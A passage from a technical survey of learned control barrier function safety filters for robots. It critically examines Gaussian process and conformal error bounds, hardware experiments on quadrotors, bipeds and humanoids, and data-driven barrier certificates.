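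This takes about N² operations per iteration, where N is the number of measurements. With 1,000 measurements, 20 iterations take 2 × 10⁷ operations, compared with 3 × 10⁸ for a full factorisation. The bound assumes a known RKHS norm and noise-free measurements. Cao and colleagues apply it to Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at a target, but the same variance could be used in a barrier constraint.

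### A model of fixed size

Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, update the GP at every step without letting it grow. They assume that f and g are known and that an unknown residual, which depends only on the state, adds to the drift. In their tests the model always contains 100 measurements. Half of these form a local group that keeps the model accurate near the current state, and the other half form a global group that preserves what it has learned elsewhere. Every millisecond, the algorithm does the following:

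1. It adds the new measurement to the local group.
2. It moves the local measurement with the least weight in the current prediction to the global group.
3. It deletes the measurement in the global group that is most correlated with the rest of the data.

If the model simply kept the latest 100 measurements, it would cover only 0.1 seconds of motion.

Updating the stored inverse after replacing one measurement takes about 100² operations, while recomputing it takes about 100³. Gutierrez and Hoagg report no computing times, but an update and a prediction need several passes of about 100² operations, which would take well under 0.1 ms even at 10⁹ operations per second. A control rate of 1,000 Hz therefore looks realistic on modest hardware.

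The error bound multiplies the GP's standard deviation by

β = √(b² + p − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y)

where b is a limit on the RKHS norm, p is the number of measurements and ρ is the largest possible measurement error. There is no δ. If b and ρ are correct, the bound holds with certainty for every possible data set, so deleting measurements does not use up any failure probability. The paper also describes the noise as Gaussian with standard deviation ρ, which contradicts a hard limit. The bound requires the squared errors to add up to at most pρ², and with such Gaussian noise, nearly half of all sets of 100 measurements would exceed that total.

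The formula can also give too small an error bound if the dynamics change. Suppose that b = 100 and ρ = 1, as in the pendulum test, and the prior standard deviation is 10. All 100 measurements come from the same state, half of them −10 from before a change and half +10 from after it. These conflicting measurements make the last term in the formula large, so β falls from about 100 to 10. The posterior standard deviation is 0.1, so the claimed error bound is 1, while the true error is 10. The theorem rules this case out by assuming a fixed residual, but on a real robot, conflicting data would shrink the error bound.

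The filter has a closed-form solution, so it needs no solver. Its slack variable is multiplied by h, or by the last function in the chain at higher relative degree, so the slack term vanishes at the boundary and cannot permit a violation there. Because the filter puts no limits on the action, a solution always exists if the action affects the barrier at the boundary. To avoid jumps, the controller blends each new model with the previous one over the first tenth of a millisecond. By the theorem, the system stays in the safe set for as long as its equations have a solution. The paper omits the proof as standard.

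Both tests were simulations. In the first, a pendulum had to stay within 45° of upright while following a swing that reached 99% of that limit. Gutierrez and Hoagg compared three versions:

- With the learned model in both the filter and the task controller, the pendulum followed the swing, and the filter eventually stopped intervening.
- With the initial error bound in the filter, about 1,005 rad/s², the filter intervened whenever the pendulum came near the limit.
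- With the initial estimate in the task controller, the pendulum did not follow the swing.

All three versions were safe in both tests. The second test used a two-wheeled robot on a 30° slope, with four obstacles, walls and speed limits. Only the fully adaptive version performed this task properly. With the initial error bound, the filter intervened all the time.

The theorem does not cover either simulation. The simulated friction and drag contain tanh, which gives the residual an infinite RKHS norm under the squared exponential kernel, so no value of b is large enough. The model's error still stayed within the claimed bound in both simulations.

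### Holding an action between updates

The simulated controllers of Gutierrez and Hoagg also hold each action for 1 ms, but their theorem assumes continuous time. The margin that compensates for holding the action must be at least as large as the most the barrier expression can fall before the next update.

For the car, with α(h) = h, the expression is ḣ + h. If the closing speed is at most 20 m/s and the acceleration at most 3 m/s², the expression falls by at most 28.4 per second while the filter holds an action. The margin is then 2.8 at 10 Hz, 0.28 at 100 Hz and 0.03 at 1,000 Hz. Because α has slope 1, the car settles the same number of metres further inside the boundary, which at 100 Hz adds 28 cm to the gap.

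Slow computation increases the margin needed, because the state changes while the filter computes the action. Each action stays in effect until the next one replaces it, and by then the measurement it was based on is as old as the control period plus the computing time. With a 25 ms period and the cart-pole's computing time of 11.8 ms, the car would need a margin of about 1.0 m. If each step took 60.4 ms to compute and the next started only when the previous one finished, the margin would be 3.4 m.

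Lederer and colleagues' theorem for actions held constant over each control period T uses a margin of φT. The constant φ is the product of how fast the constraint can change with the state and how fast the state can move. Both factors increase with the limit on the action, so doubling a large limit makes φ about four times as large. The printed theorem requires T to be below the larger of two values, but the proof needs T to be below both.

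Their simulations do not seem to use the margin from the theorem. They set the bound on the unknown drift to 49,000, although rolling resistance slows the simulated car by only about 0.3 m/s². With that bound, the formula would keep the car at least 4.9 m inside the boundary at a period of 0.0001 seconds, and 490 m inside at 0.01 seconds. The simulated car settled much closer to the boundary than this.

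The discrete-time condition of Cheng and colleagues needs no such margin, because their model predicts the state after a full step with the action held. However, the condition protects the system only at the sampling instants. For the car with the same limits, h changes by at most 25.4 m per second, so between two safe instants 0.01 seconds apart it can fall no lower than −0.13 m. Placing the boundary 0.13 m earlier keeps the car safe between instants too.

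At 100 Hz, an exact GP with 1,000 measurements leaves almost the entire period for the optimisation, and the car's holding margin is modest. At 1,000 Hz, a model of fixed size is still practical, but a cone program would need a much faster solver step than the one timed on the cart-pole. The sampling rate is therefore not the main obstacle to a guarantee for these filters, if the designer adds the holding margin and the other assumptions hold.

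The bandit method's guarantee is much harder to keep at such rates. At the 100 kHz that Capone and colleagues simulated, the assumed processor can perform only 10⁵ operations per step, which is enough to compute one variance from about 300 measurements. Most robot sensors also take measurements far less often than that. Capone and colleagues suggest limiting the allowed actions so that the state changes more slowly, and updating the model as quickly as possible after each measurement.

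## Experiments on physical robots

A filter that meets its deadline still has to work on a machine with noisy sensors, slow motors and changing surroundings. Many influential methods have not been tested on physical machines. Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF only in simulation. The same is true of the event-triggered methods of Castañeda and colleagues and of Lederer and colleagues, the bandit exploration of Capone and colleagues, and the fixed-size GP of Gutierrez and Hoagg. Choi and colleagues ran a GP filter on the physical cart-pole with the 25 ms target. Most other learned models used in barrier filters on physical robots are neural networks.

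### Correcting the prediction without an error bound

The simplest approach adds the learned residual to the nominal model and treats the result as exact. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) tried this on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The barrier function limited how fast the vehicle could tip. Two neural networks learned the error in ḣ, one for the drift and one for the effect of the motor.

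The training data came from three runs in which the Segway followed a fixed speed profile with the uncorrected filter. With that filter, h fell below zero about three seconds into the profile. After training, the Segway repeated the profile and h stayed positive. The published result is this single comparison, on the manoeuvre that supplied the training data. It shows that a learned correction can remove a known violation, but not how the filter would handle a new manoeuvre. The team also trained the model between runs, using data collected with a filter that did not keep the Segway safe.

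Separating the error in the drift from the error in the action's effect requires data from different actions in similar states. Such data are harder to collect on a two-legged walking robot, because varied actions are likely to make it fall. In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) therefore learn only the total error in ḣ under the controller that produced the data. This error changes when the filter changes, so they repeat the procedure over several runs.

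The car with brakes at 80% of their modelled strength shows how this converges. In the first run, the filter commands 1.11 m/s² of braking, and ḣ is 0.4 m/s lower than predicted. The corrected filter allows for this error and commands 1.33 m/s² in the same state. Because the car now brakes harder, the weak brakes put ḣ 0.48 m/s below the model's prediction, so it is still 0.08 m/s below its target. After one more run, the shortfall is 0.016 m/s.

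Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues analyse the remaining error with projection-to-state safety. This is input-to-state safety applied only to the part of the disturbance that affects ḣ, so each improvement in the model shrinks the possible violation. The filter does not subtract an error bound. They tested the filter on AMBER-3M, a biped with four motors that had to place its feet on stepping stones while walking dynamically. They report that learning improved safety in simulation and on the robot, and they describe the work as the first experimental use of CBFs for safety on a biped.

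In both of these tests, the team trained the model while the robot was not running. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, instead trained a neural network during the flight of a Crazyflie, a 38 g quadrotor. Its reference path was a circle of radius 0.8 m around a point, but it had to stay at least 1 m from that point, so the filter had to push it outwards constantly. A fan blew an 18 km/h wind across part of the circle.

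Over ten flights, the quadrotor with online learning spent 35.3% of the time outside the safe set, compared with 31.1% for a filter that did not adapt. A network trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight data reduced this to 15.9%. These percentages cover only the two 45° arcs where the wind mattered most. The quadrotor also went further outside the safe set with online learning. The lowest value of h averaged −0.55, or about 0.67 m from the centre, compared with −0.34, or 0.81 m, without adaptation.

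Online learning did help later in the flight. After the first minute, the quadrotor flew an average of 4.3 cm from the boundary, compared with 8.3 cm without adaptation. The problems occurred early, when the network had little data and the filter made no allowance for error in the network's predictions.

### Fixed margins and learned noise

One remedy is to keep a fixed margin in the constraint while the model learns. *Barrier-certified* learning of this kind ran on a brushbot, a small robot that moves by vibrating on brushes, in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (2018). The brushbot suits the purpose because its motion depends on the state of its brushes and the floor, and no simulator for it exists. The model is learned during the run. If Δx is the change in state that the learned model predicts for one step, the filter requires

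∇h(x)·Δx ≥ −ηh(x) + (ν/2)‖Δx‖² + ρ

The term with ν accounts for the curvature of h over the step, and ρ is the margin for model error. The designer chooses ρ in advance, so it does not shrink as the model improves or grow when the dynamics change.

The theory instead covers recovery after a sudden change. In a simulation, a quadrotor had to stay within 3 m of a set height, and its thrust became five times as effective after 20 seconds. With an adaptive model that corrected itself at every step, the quadrotor returned to the safe set. With a GP model, it approached the safe set only slowly, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a GP continues to give weight to measurements of the old dynamics.

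A margin can also come from a learned description of the robot's randomness. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall with 23 motorised joints. The filter adjusts only the walking velocity that a person or planner requests. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning or supplied by the manufacturer, turns that velocity into steps. The residual is the difference between the requested and the actual motion.

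A generative network, trained between runs on about six minutes of walking data per controller, outputs a distribution of residuals given the last four states and commands. The filter requires the expected value of the barrier function h at the next step to be at least a fixed fraction of its current value. Because h is concave, random variation in the next state lowers its expected value, so the constraint subtracts a term proportional to the learned variance in the direction of the obstacle.

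Like the bound in CAPSULE, that term accounts for the variation in motion that the network predicts, but not for possible errors in the network's predictions. The filter runs at 100 Hz, while the network updates the mean and variance at 0.83 Hz, so the estimate can be 1.2 seconds old.

SHIELD converts the constraint into a probability using a concentration inequality, which bounds how likely a sum of random changes is to drift far from its expected value. This gives a bound on the chance of leaving the safe set within a window of K steps. For longer runs, Yang and colleagues add the risks of successive windows. In their simulations a window was 10 steps of 0.01 seconds, so a minute contains 600 windows. Keeping the total risk over a minute below 1% would require a risk of about 1 in 60,000 per window. The proof of the tightened constraint also covers only one obstacle.

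The filter steered the real humanoid past single and multiple fixed obstacles without contact. With a barrier filter that ignored the residual, the robot either hit the obstacle or moved so cautiously that it took almost twice as long. Outdoors, the robot also avoided people while an operator steered it towards them with a joystick. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of hardware runs or a violation rate, so these tests demonstrate the method but don't measure its reliability.

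Other barrier filters have worked on hardware without learning the dynamics. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) reports safe runs on a drone and a quadruped. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) learns the barrier function offline from numerical solutions and then uses it on ground and flying robots. Neither paper tests an error bound that changes with the data.

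### A neural residual with a conformal bound

The most complete hardware test of such a bound is in *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the 2025 quadrotor study. *Neural Barriers* keeps the neural residual and adds an error bound from conformal prediction.

The nominal model is a double integrator, which treats the quadrotor as a point whose acceleration the controller commands directly. The network predicts a state-dependent residual d(x) that is added to the drift, so it captures wind but not errors in how the quadrotor responds to commands.

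Pan and colleagues use a neural ordinary differential equation to avoid training on noisy measured accelerations. A solver starts from a recorded state and integrates the nominal model plus the network to the time of the next recorded state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded states. The method also works when the samples are unevenly spaced.

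The residual estimate is a weighted sum of three small networks, with older networks weighted less. Each round of training adds a new network and removes the oldest, so the model can adapt to a change in the wind without discarding everything it has learned.

The error bound comes from predictions on data that the current model has not been trained on. For each recent sample, the score is the largest error in any component of the predicted residual. Newer scores get more weight. With n stored scores, score number i has weight

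wᵢ = ρ^(n+1−i)

where ρ, here a forgetting rate, lies between 0 and 1. The method adds one imaginary score of infinite size with weight 1, to represent the unknown next error. The bound D is the smallest number for which the scores up to D hold a share 1 − a of the total weight, where a is the accepted miss rate.

In the flights, a was 0.1 and the filter kept up to 120 scores, about one second of data. With almost equal weights, D is the 109th smallest score, so a gust has to produce about 12 large errors, which takes 0.1 seconds, before D rises to match them. Lowering ρ makes the filter forget faster, which shortens this delay. But if ρ is 0.9 or less, the imaginary score always holds more than a tenth of the weight, and a 90% bound is infinite.

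The filter then looks for the action that is nearest to the proposed one and satisfies the barrier condition for every residual within D of the prediction. This search is still a quadratic program because the uncertainty affects only the drift.

Three processes run at different rates:

- The filter computes an action 100 times per second, using the latest available model and bound.
- The conformal procedure updates the bound 10 times per second.
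- The network finishes training about twice per second and then replaces the previous model.

When a new model arrives, the computer clears the old scores, because they describe the previous model's errors. Training runs separately from control, so slow training never delays an action. In the 2025 study, with 16 neurons per layer, a control step took 1.4 ms and training on ten seconds of data took 0.55 seconds. With 64 neurons per layer, these times rose to 2.4 ms and 1.33 seconds. An adaptive barrier filter that used the same ten seconds of data inside the control loop needed 51 ms per step, far too long to run at 100 Hz.

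The bound is meant to cover the period between a change in the wind and the next good model. But conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors along a flight path are not exchangeable, because the wind at one moment resembles the wind a moment later and then changes when the quadrotor leaves the airstream. Weighting recent errors more heavily reduces this problem but does not remove it, yet Pan and colleagues state the coverage as if it held in full.

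### Simulated disturbances

Pan and colleagues first measured coverage in simulation, where the true residual is known. A robot had to follow a circle of radius 2 m inside a forbidden sphere of radius 3 m, so the best it could do was stay just outside the sphere. The disturbance pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two.

The coverage target was only 60%, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start. The table gives the average distance from the sphere over ten runs, with the achieved coverage in brackets for the learned filters.

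| Filter | Pulling | Pushing | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learned residual | 1.61 m | 2.96 m | 1.59 m |
| Robust adaptive, tuned | 0.10 m | 0.85 m | 0.28 m |
| Learned online | 0.16 m (59%) | 0.18 m (67%) | 0.36 m (64%) |
| Learned beforehand | 0.05 m (82%) | 0.05 m (76%) | 0.16 m (70%) |
| Learned online, theorem's bound | 1.10 m (80%) | 1.45 m (83%) | 2.62 m (97%) |

Without a disturbance, the robust filter kept 0.04 m away. The learned filters kept nearly the same distance and never left the safe set. The robust adaptive filter, which estimates constants in a known formula, also stayed safe against the constant pull and push, but it spent 42.5% of the time inside the sphere when the disturbance alternated. In another test with several obstacles, coverage with the ordinary bound ranged from 57% to 74%, again without violations.

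Comparing these results with the 2025 simulations shows how much the error bound matters. In the simulations, which used the same three disturbances but no bound, the online filter spent between 38% and 52% of the time outside the safe set, compared with none here. The two studies also used different values of α, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

Pan and colleagues compare the 100% safety they observed with their 60% target, but that target is for the share of moments at which the bound contains the residual, not for safety. A robot can stay safe even when the bound fails to contain the residual, partly because D covers the largest error in any direction, whereas only errors towards the obstacle are dangerous. Also, as with exploratory actions, a brief violation of the barrier condition can be harmless.

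### The bound that the theorem proves

The learned filters in the table use two different bounds because nobody can measure the true residual on a real robot. The ordinary version estimates it with a finite difference, dividing the change between two successive states by the time between them and then subtracting the nominal model's prediction. Sensor noise and averaging over the interval make this estimate inexact, so a bound that covers the estimate may not cover the true residual.

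The paper's theorem avoids the estimate by working from errors in predicted states. If predicted states are within q of the actual ones with high enough probability, the error in the residual is at most

(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q

The designer has to know L_t and L_h, which bound how fast the true and learned residuals vary with the state, and l_t and l_h, which bound how fast the actual and predicted states move.

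This version is far more conservative. Against the alternating disturbance, it kept the robot 2.62 m away, while the robust filter that learned no residual kept it 1.59 m away. The part of the formula without q does not shrink as the model improves, so learning loses most of its benefit when the disturbance varies rapidly.

The printed formula also needs a correction. The proof compares predicted and actual states at two moments one second apart, but the filter scores predictions only one sample, or 0.01 seconds, ahead. If the learned residual is wrong by a constant 1 m/s² and neither residual varies with the state, a prediction one sample ahead is wrong by only 0.01 m/s. The formula then gives a bound of 0.02 m/s², one fiftieth of the actual error. Dividing the prediction error by the length of the time step fixes the scale. In the simulations, the terms without q were large enough to keep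 coverage above the target even without this correction.

### Flights in fan wind

In the flights, the same 38 g quadrotor followed a figure eight around two obstacles. The filter had to keep it at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle, although the reference path was closer than that for more than four fifths of every 25-second lap. Three box fans about 0.3 m beyond one end of the path produced a 7.6 m/s wind. A motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position, and a laptop computed the commands and sent them by radio.

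Pan and colleagues raised the coverage target to 90% and flew each filter five times. The table gives averages over those flights, with distances measured from the 1 m boundary.

| Filter | Time outside safe set | Average distance | Lowest h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.00% | 0.13 m | 0.07 |
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.27 m | 0.02 |
| Robust adaptive, state-dependent formula | 53.14% | 0.06 m | −0.11 |
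| Robust adaptive, constant formula | 53.01% | 0.06 m | −0.14 |
| Learned online, after 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m | −0.23 |
| Learned online, after 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m | −0.01 |
| Learned beforehand, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m | −0.03 |
| Learned beforehand, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 m | −0.05 |

The robust filter estimates a limit on the residual from recent data and guards against the worst case. It was the safest filter in wind, but it kept the quadrotor twice as far from the boundary as in still air. Online learning removed most of that extra distance, but the quadrotor spent slightly more time outside the safe set. The robust adaptive filters kept the quadrotor closest to the boundary, but it was outside the safe set for about half of each flight.

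If every flight lasted 150 seconds, as the plotted ones did, 0.38% is about 0.6 seconds per flight and 1.43% is about 2.1 seconds. If h is the squared distance minus 1 m², as in the simulations, a lowest value of −0.01 means an intrusion of 5 mm. A value of −0.23 means about 12 cm, which is more serious if the margin around the obstacle is thin.

The amount of data collected before the first training round explains much of this difference. At 120 samples per second, 500 samples take about 4 seconds, or a sixth of a lap, so the first network was trained on data from only a small part of the path. Collecting 2,400 samples takes 20 seconds, which is most of a lap and probably includes the wind.

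More training did not always make the flights safer. The second stage of training in advance added 150 seconds of data from flights with the learned filter. The quadrotor then flew closer to the boundary, 0.12 m away on average instead of 0.14 m, but spent more than three times as long outside the safe set. A better model makes recent errors smaller, which reduces D and leaves less room for a sudden gust. With only five flights, the extra time outside the safe set could also be due to chance.

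*Neural Barriers* claims in its abstract that the approach "guarantees safety at all time", but its conclusion limits this to a probabilistic bound under smoothness assumptions. The violations were small, but they contradict the abstract's claim. They do not contradict the theorem, because the flights used the finite-difference version instead of the theorem's bound. Pan and colleagues also smoothed both the estimated and the predicted residual with a Kalman filter to reduce noise. Smoothing delays and flattens sudden changes, so the scores can be too small just as the quadrotor enters the airstream.

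Even an exact 90% bound would fail at about 1,500 of the 15,000 actions that the filter computes in 150 seconds. Guaranteeing 99% confidence for the whole flight by adding up the failure probabilities would require a miss rate below one in a million at each step. A conformal bound based on 120 scores cannot reach that rate, because the method adds an infinite score that always holds at least 1/121 of the weight, so any target above 99.2% makes the bound infinite. Keeping far more scores would allow a higher target, but most of them would then come from old wind conditions.

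### How many flights a guarantee needs

A theorem with failure probability δ usually concerns whole runs, so the natural test is to count the runs in which the system left the safe set. If none of n independent runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 45% after five safe flights and 26% after ten. Supporting a claim of δ = 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or about 12.5 hours of testing at 150 seconds per run, which is feasible for a small quadrotor but much less so for a humanoid.

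The average time outside the safe set doesn't show how many flights left it. An average of 0.38% could come from one flight with a three-second violation or from short violations in all five flights. Since the average is above zero, at least one flight must have left the safe set. If the true chance of a safe flight were 90%, at least one of five flights would fail 41% of the time, so that result would not be evidence against the claim, whereas five failures would make the claim untenable.

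Small experiments can therefore expose a badly wrong guarantee much more easily than they can confirm a good one. With δ = 1%, the probability of two failures in five runs would be only about 0.1%, so an engineer who saw them should suspect the assumptions rather than bad luck. The flights with robust adaptive filters provided this kind of evidence, since a filter that spends half its time outside the safe set is clearly using a formula or an error bound that does not fit the wind.

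The measurements within each flight give more information about the error bound than the number of flights does. A 150-second flight at 120 Hz yields 18,000 predictions, each of which can be checked against the measured outcome. Successive errors are similar, so the effective sample size is much smaller, but it is still large enough to show whether a 90% bound covers roughly 90% of the errors and where on the path it fails. Reporting coverage separately for the seconds just after the quadrotor enters the wind would test the bound when safety depends on it most.

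Repeated flights by the same quadrotor in the same wind directly test a frequentist bound. For a Bayesian bound, however, 299 flights with one quadrotor and one fan arrangement count as only one draw from the prior, regardless of the results.

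## Barrier certificates computed directly from trajectory data

The filters described so far learn a model from data and then use it to check actions. Other methods search for a barrier function whose conditions can be verified from the recorded data, without fitting a model. *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis* (2024) calls these methods direct, and those that identify a model first indirect. The method of Jagtap and colleagues is indirect because it fits GPs before searching for a barrier function.

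Most of this work computes a controller together with the barrier function and calls the function a control barrier certificate. It also reverses the sign convention used for h, so the certificate B is low where the system starts and high in the unsafe region. The controller must keep B from rising.

### Checking the conditions at sampled states

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, consider systems with random disturbances. Their certificate is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

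- B ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- B ≥ λ at every unsafe state, for some λ above 1.
- The expected value of B rises by at most c in one step, from any state.

The chance of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most (1 + cH)/λ. The third condition is the difficult one, because it contains the unknown dynamics and has to hold at infinitely many states. The scenario approach replaces it with a finite list of conditions:

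1. Draw N states independently at random and start the system in each.
2. Record the next state. Repeat this many times from each state, to average out the disturbance.
3. Write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. At each sampled state, the conditions are linear in those coefficients.
4. Solve a convex program for the coefficients that minimise K, the largest amount by which any sampled condition fails. If K is negative, they all hold with room to spare.

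This leaves the states that nobody sampled. A standard result covers most of them. If the program has d unknown coefficients and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

then, with confidence 1 − β, the conditions fail on at most a share ε of the states. For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and 10 coefficients, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 samples. The formula is a simplification, and the exact condition behind it needs only about 3,260. Confidence is cheap, since reducing β to 10⁻¹² adds fewer than 2,800 samples to the 4,764. Reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the number by ten.

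### From most states to all states

The chance of leaving the safe set can be higher than 1% even when the failure share is only 1%. Suppose the samples for the car cover speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and gaps from 0 to 100 m. A strip one metre wide along the boundary D = 1.8v makes up 1% of that region. The conditions could fail throughout this strip, and any car that leaves the safe set has to cross it.

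Salamati and colleagues close this gap with a Lipschitz constant L for the conditions. If the conditions fail on at most a share ε of the states, any ball containing a larger share must include a state where they hold. Every state is therefore within some distance r of such a state, and the values of the conditions change by at most Lr over that distance. If the program's K is −Lr or lower, the conditions hold everywhere.

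The method needs many more samples as the number of state variables n grows, because the share of the state space inside a ball of radius r shrinks as rⁿ. The table shows the results of the simple formula for states in a box with sides of length 1, with r = 0.1, 10 coefficients and β = 10⁻⁶.

| State variables | Required ε | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10⁻³ | 6,100 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 91,000 |
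| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 590 million |
| 12 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Halving r multiplies the number by about 2ⁿ. A robot with twelve state variables is therefore out of reach, whatever the computer.

### What the scenario approach has certified

Salamati and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. In each case, the certificate promised safety with a probability of at least 80%.

| System | Sampled states | Repeats per state | Period covered | Confidence |
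|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures in three rooms | 6 million | 400 | 15 minutes | 99% |
| Car in a lane | 6 million | 3,000 | 0.3 seconds | 90% |
| Room with a heater | 1.5 million | 833,330 | 5 hours | 95% |

The first two examples check a system without designing a controller for it, and both are easy. The car starts within 0.5 m of the centre of its lane and travels at 5 m/s, so it covers 1.5 m in 0.3 seconds. It cannot reach the unsafe region, which begins 6 m from the centre, in that time, yet the method certifies only 80% after 18 billion recorded transitions. Recording that many on a real car, at 0.1 seconds each, would take 57 years.

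The rooms are unheated, start at 17 to 18 °C and have surroundings at 10 °C. The comfort zone runs from 17 to 29 °C, but the unsafe set contains only temperatures above 29 °C. According to the printed equations, all the rooms cool below 17 °C within the 15 minutes, which the certificate does not rule out. When the model is known, the same kind of certificate gives 87.5% instead of 80%, so much of the looseness comes from the polynomial barrier rather than the sampling.

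For the heater, the program also computes a controller, a polynomial that turns the temperature into a heater setting. All 10,000 test runs were safe, which puts the true failure rate below about 0.03%, far under the 20% that the certificate allows. The printed polynomial probably contains a misprint, because it gives a setting of about 6.3 at 22 °C, although settings run from 0 to 1. Salamati and colleagues also tried to certify a 90% chance of safety, but the smallest K was positive, about 2.1 with 3 million sampled states. Sampling more states cannot lower K because it only adds constraints, so a 90% certificate would need a different polynomial or more precise averages.

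The stated confidence levels leave out two sources of error. One comes from averaging over disturbances. The proof bounds the chance that the average is wrong at one sampled state, but the program needs millions of these averages to be accurate at once. The difference is similar to that between a pointwise and a uniform GP bound. Replacing Chebyshev's inequality in the proof with a sharper one would probably fix this with little downside.

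The other is the Lipschitz constant, which Salamati and colleagues estimated in all three examples from the steepest slopes between sampled points, using a statistical fit to extrapolate to the true maximum. For the car, the estimate was 10, and the certificate fails if the true value exceeds 10.3. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (2024) also criticises scenario methods for needing a constant that may have to be estimated from the data.

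Another way to gain confidence is to test the finished certificate on fresh samples. If the conditions hold at 1,375 new random states, then with confidence 1 − β, for the same β of 10⁻⁶, they fail on less than 1% of states, regardless of the number of coefficients in the certificate. *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems* (2023) applies a similar validation test after solving a scenario program, for systems without random disturbances. The test bounds only the share of states where the conditions fail, so proving that they hold at every state still requires a Lipschitz constant.

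### Certifying every system that fits the data

The consistency approach assumes a form for the dynamics and a hard limit on the noise. These assumptions and the data define a set of possible systems, and the certificate must be valid for all of them.

Take a system with one state variable, x⁺ = ax + bu + w, where x⁺ is the next state, a and b are unknown, and the noise w is at most 0.1 in size. Suppose two steps have been recorded:

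- From x = 1 with u = 0, the next state was 1.2, so a lies between 1.1 and 1.3.
- From x = 0 with u = 1, the next state was 0.5, so b lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

The goal is to keep x between −1 and 1 with a controller u = −kx. This works if |a − bk| ≤ 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the noise. The worst cases are a = 1.3 with b = 0.4, which requires k ≥ 1, and a = 1.1 with b = 0.6, which requires k ≤ 3.33. Any k between these bounds is safe for every system that fits the data, so no best estimate of a or b is needed.

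If both recordings had used u = 0, they would not have constrained b, and no k would have worked. Control theorists call data exciting when the states and actions vary enough to avoid this. The noise limit matters just as much. If the second reading contained an error of 0.2, b could be 0.3. With a = 1.3 and k = 1, a state at the edge would then stay there without noise, and any outward noise would push it past the edge.

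With several state variables, the same reasoning uses matrices. Let the dynamics be x⁺ = Fx + Gu + w. The recorded states, actions and next states form the matrices X₀, U₀ and X₁, with one column per step, so X₁ = FX₀ + GU₀ + W. A limit on the noise W becomes a quadratic inequality in F and G that describes every system that fits the data. For a certificate B = xᵀPx and a controller u = Kx, the barrier condition is also quadratic in F and G. By the S-lemma, the data inequality implies the barrier condition if subtracting some non-negative multiple of the first from the second leaves a remainder that cannot be negative. After a change of variables, this check is a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. Any solution certifies every system that fits the data.

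Without noise, F and G disappear altogether. Choose a matrix M with X₀M = I and let K = U₀M. Then

X₁M = FX₀M + GU₀M = F + GK

so the behaviour of the controlled system is a product of two matrices, one of which is data and the other chosen by the designer. *TRUST* (2025) computes safety and stability controllers from a single trajectory using a related result, Willems and colleagues' fundamental lemma. The lemma states that one sufficiently varied trajectory of a linear system determines all the others of a given length.

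For polynomial systems, the right-hand side contains products and powers of the entries of the state x, up to a chosen degree, in place of x itself. The barrier condition then requires a polynomial in x to be nonnegative everywhere. Checking this exactly is hard, so a sum-of-squares program searches for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, and this search again reduces to a matrix inequality. *Learning Robust Safety Controllers for Uncertain Input-Affine Polynomial Systems* (2024) computes robust certificates and controllers for such systems under disturbances of limited size.

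These methods need far less data than the scenario approach. *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis* points out that scenario methods often need millions of trajectories. A linear system with twelve state variables and four motors needs at least 16 recorded steps, and more if there is noise. For a polynomial system of degree three, four state variables have 35 products and powers, counting the constant, and twelve have 455, so hundreds of steps may be enough. The steps can come from one continuous run because the argument does not rely on independent samples. With many variables, the obstacle is the size of the sum-of-squares program, whose matrices grow with the number of products.

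### Judging an action without predicting its effect

A certificate that comes with its own controller is less useful for a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent proposes other actions and a filter generally has to predict the next state to check them against B. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this objection to sampling-based methods in general in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, including one by Nejati and Zamani that combines several barrier certificates. They acknowledge that such methods need fewer samples than reinforcement learning.

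Their alternative is a function Q(x,u) of the state x and action u. If Q(x,u) ≤ 0 at a safe state, the next state is also safe, and every safe state has at least one such action. The filter picks the best action with Q ≤ 0 without evaluating the dynamics.

One way to learn Q starts from an expert controller that is already safe from some starting states. Two neural networks learn Q and a second function q, which is at most zero on safe states, to satisfy two conditions:

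- Q at the expert's action is at most βq(x), where β is now a constant below 1.
- q at the next state is at most Q(x,u), for every action.

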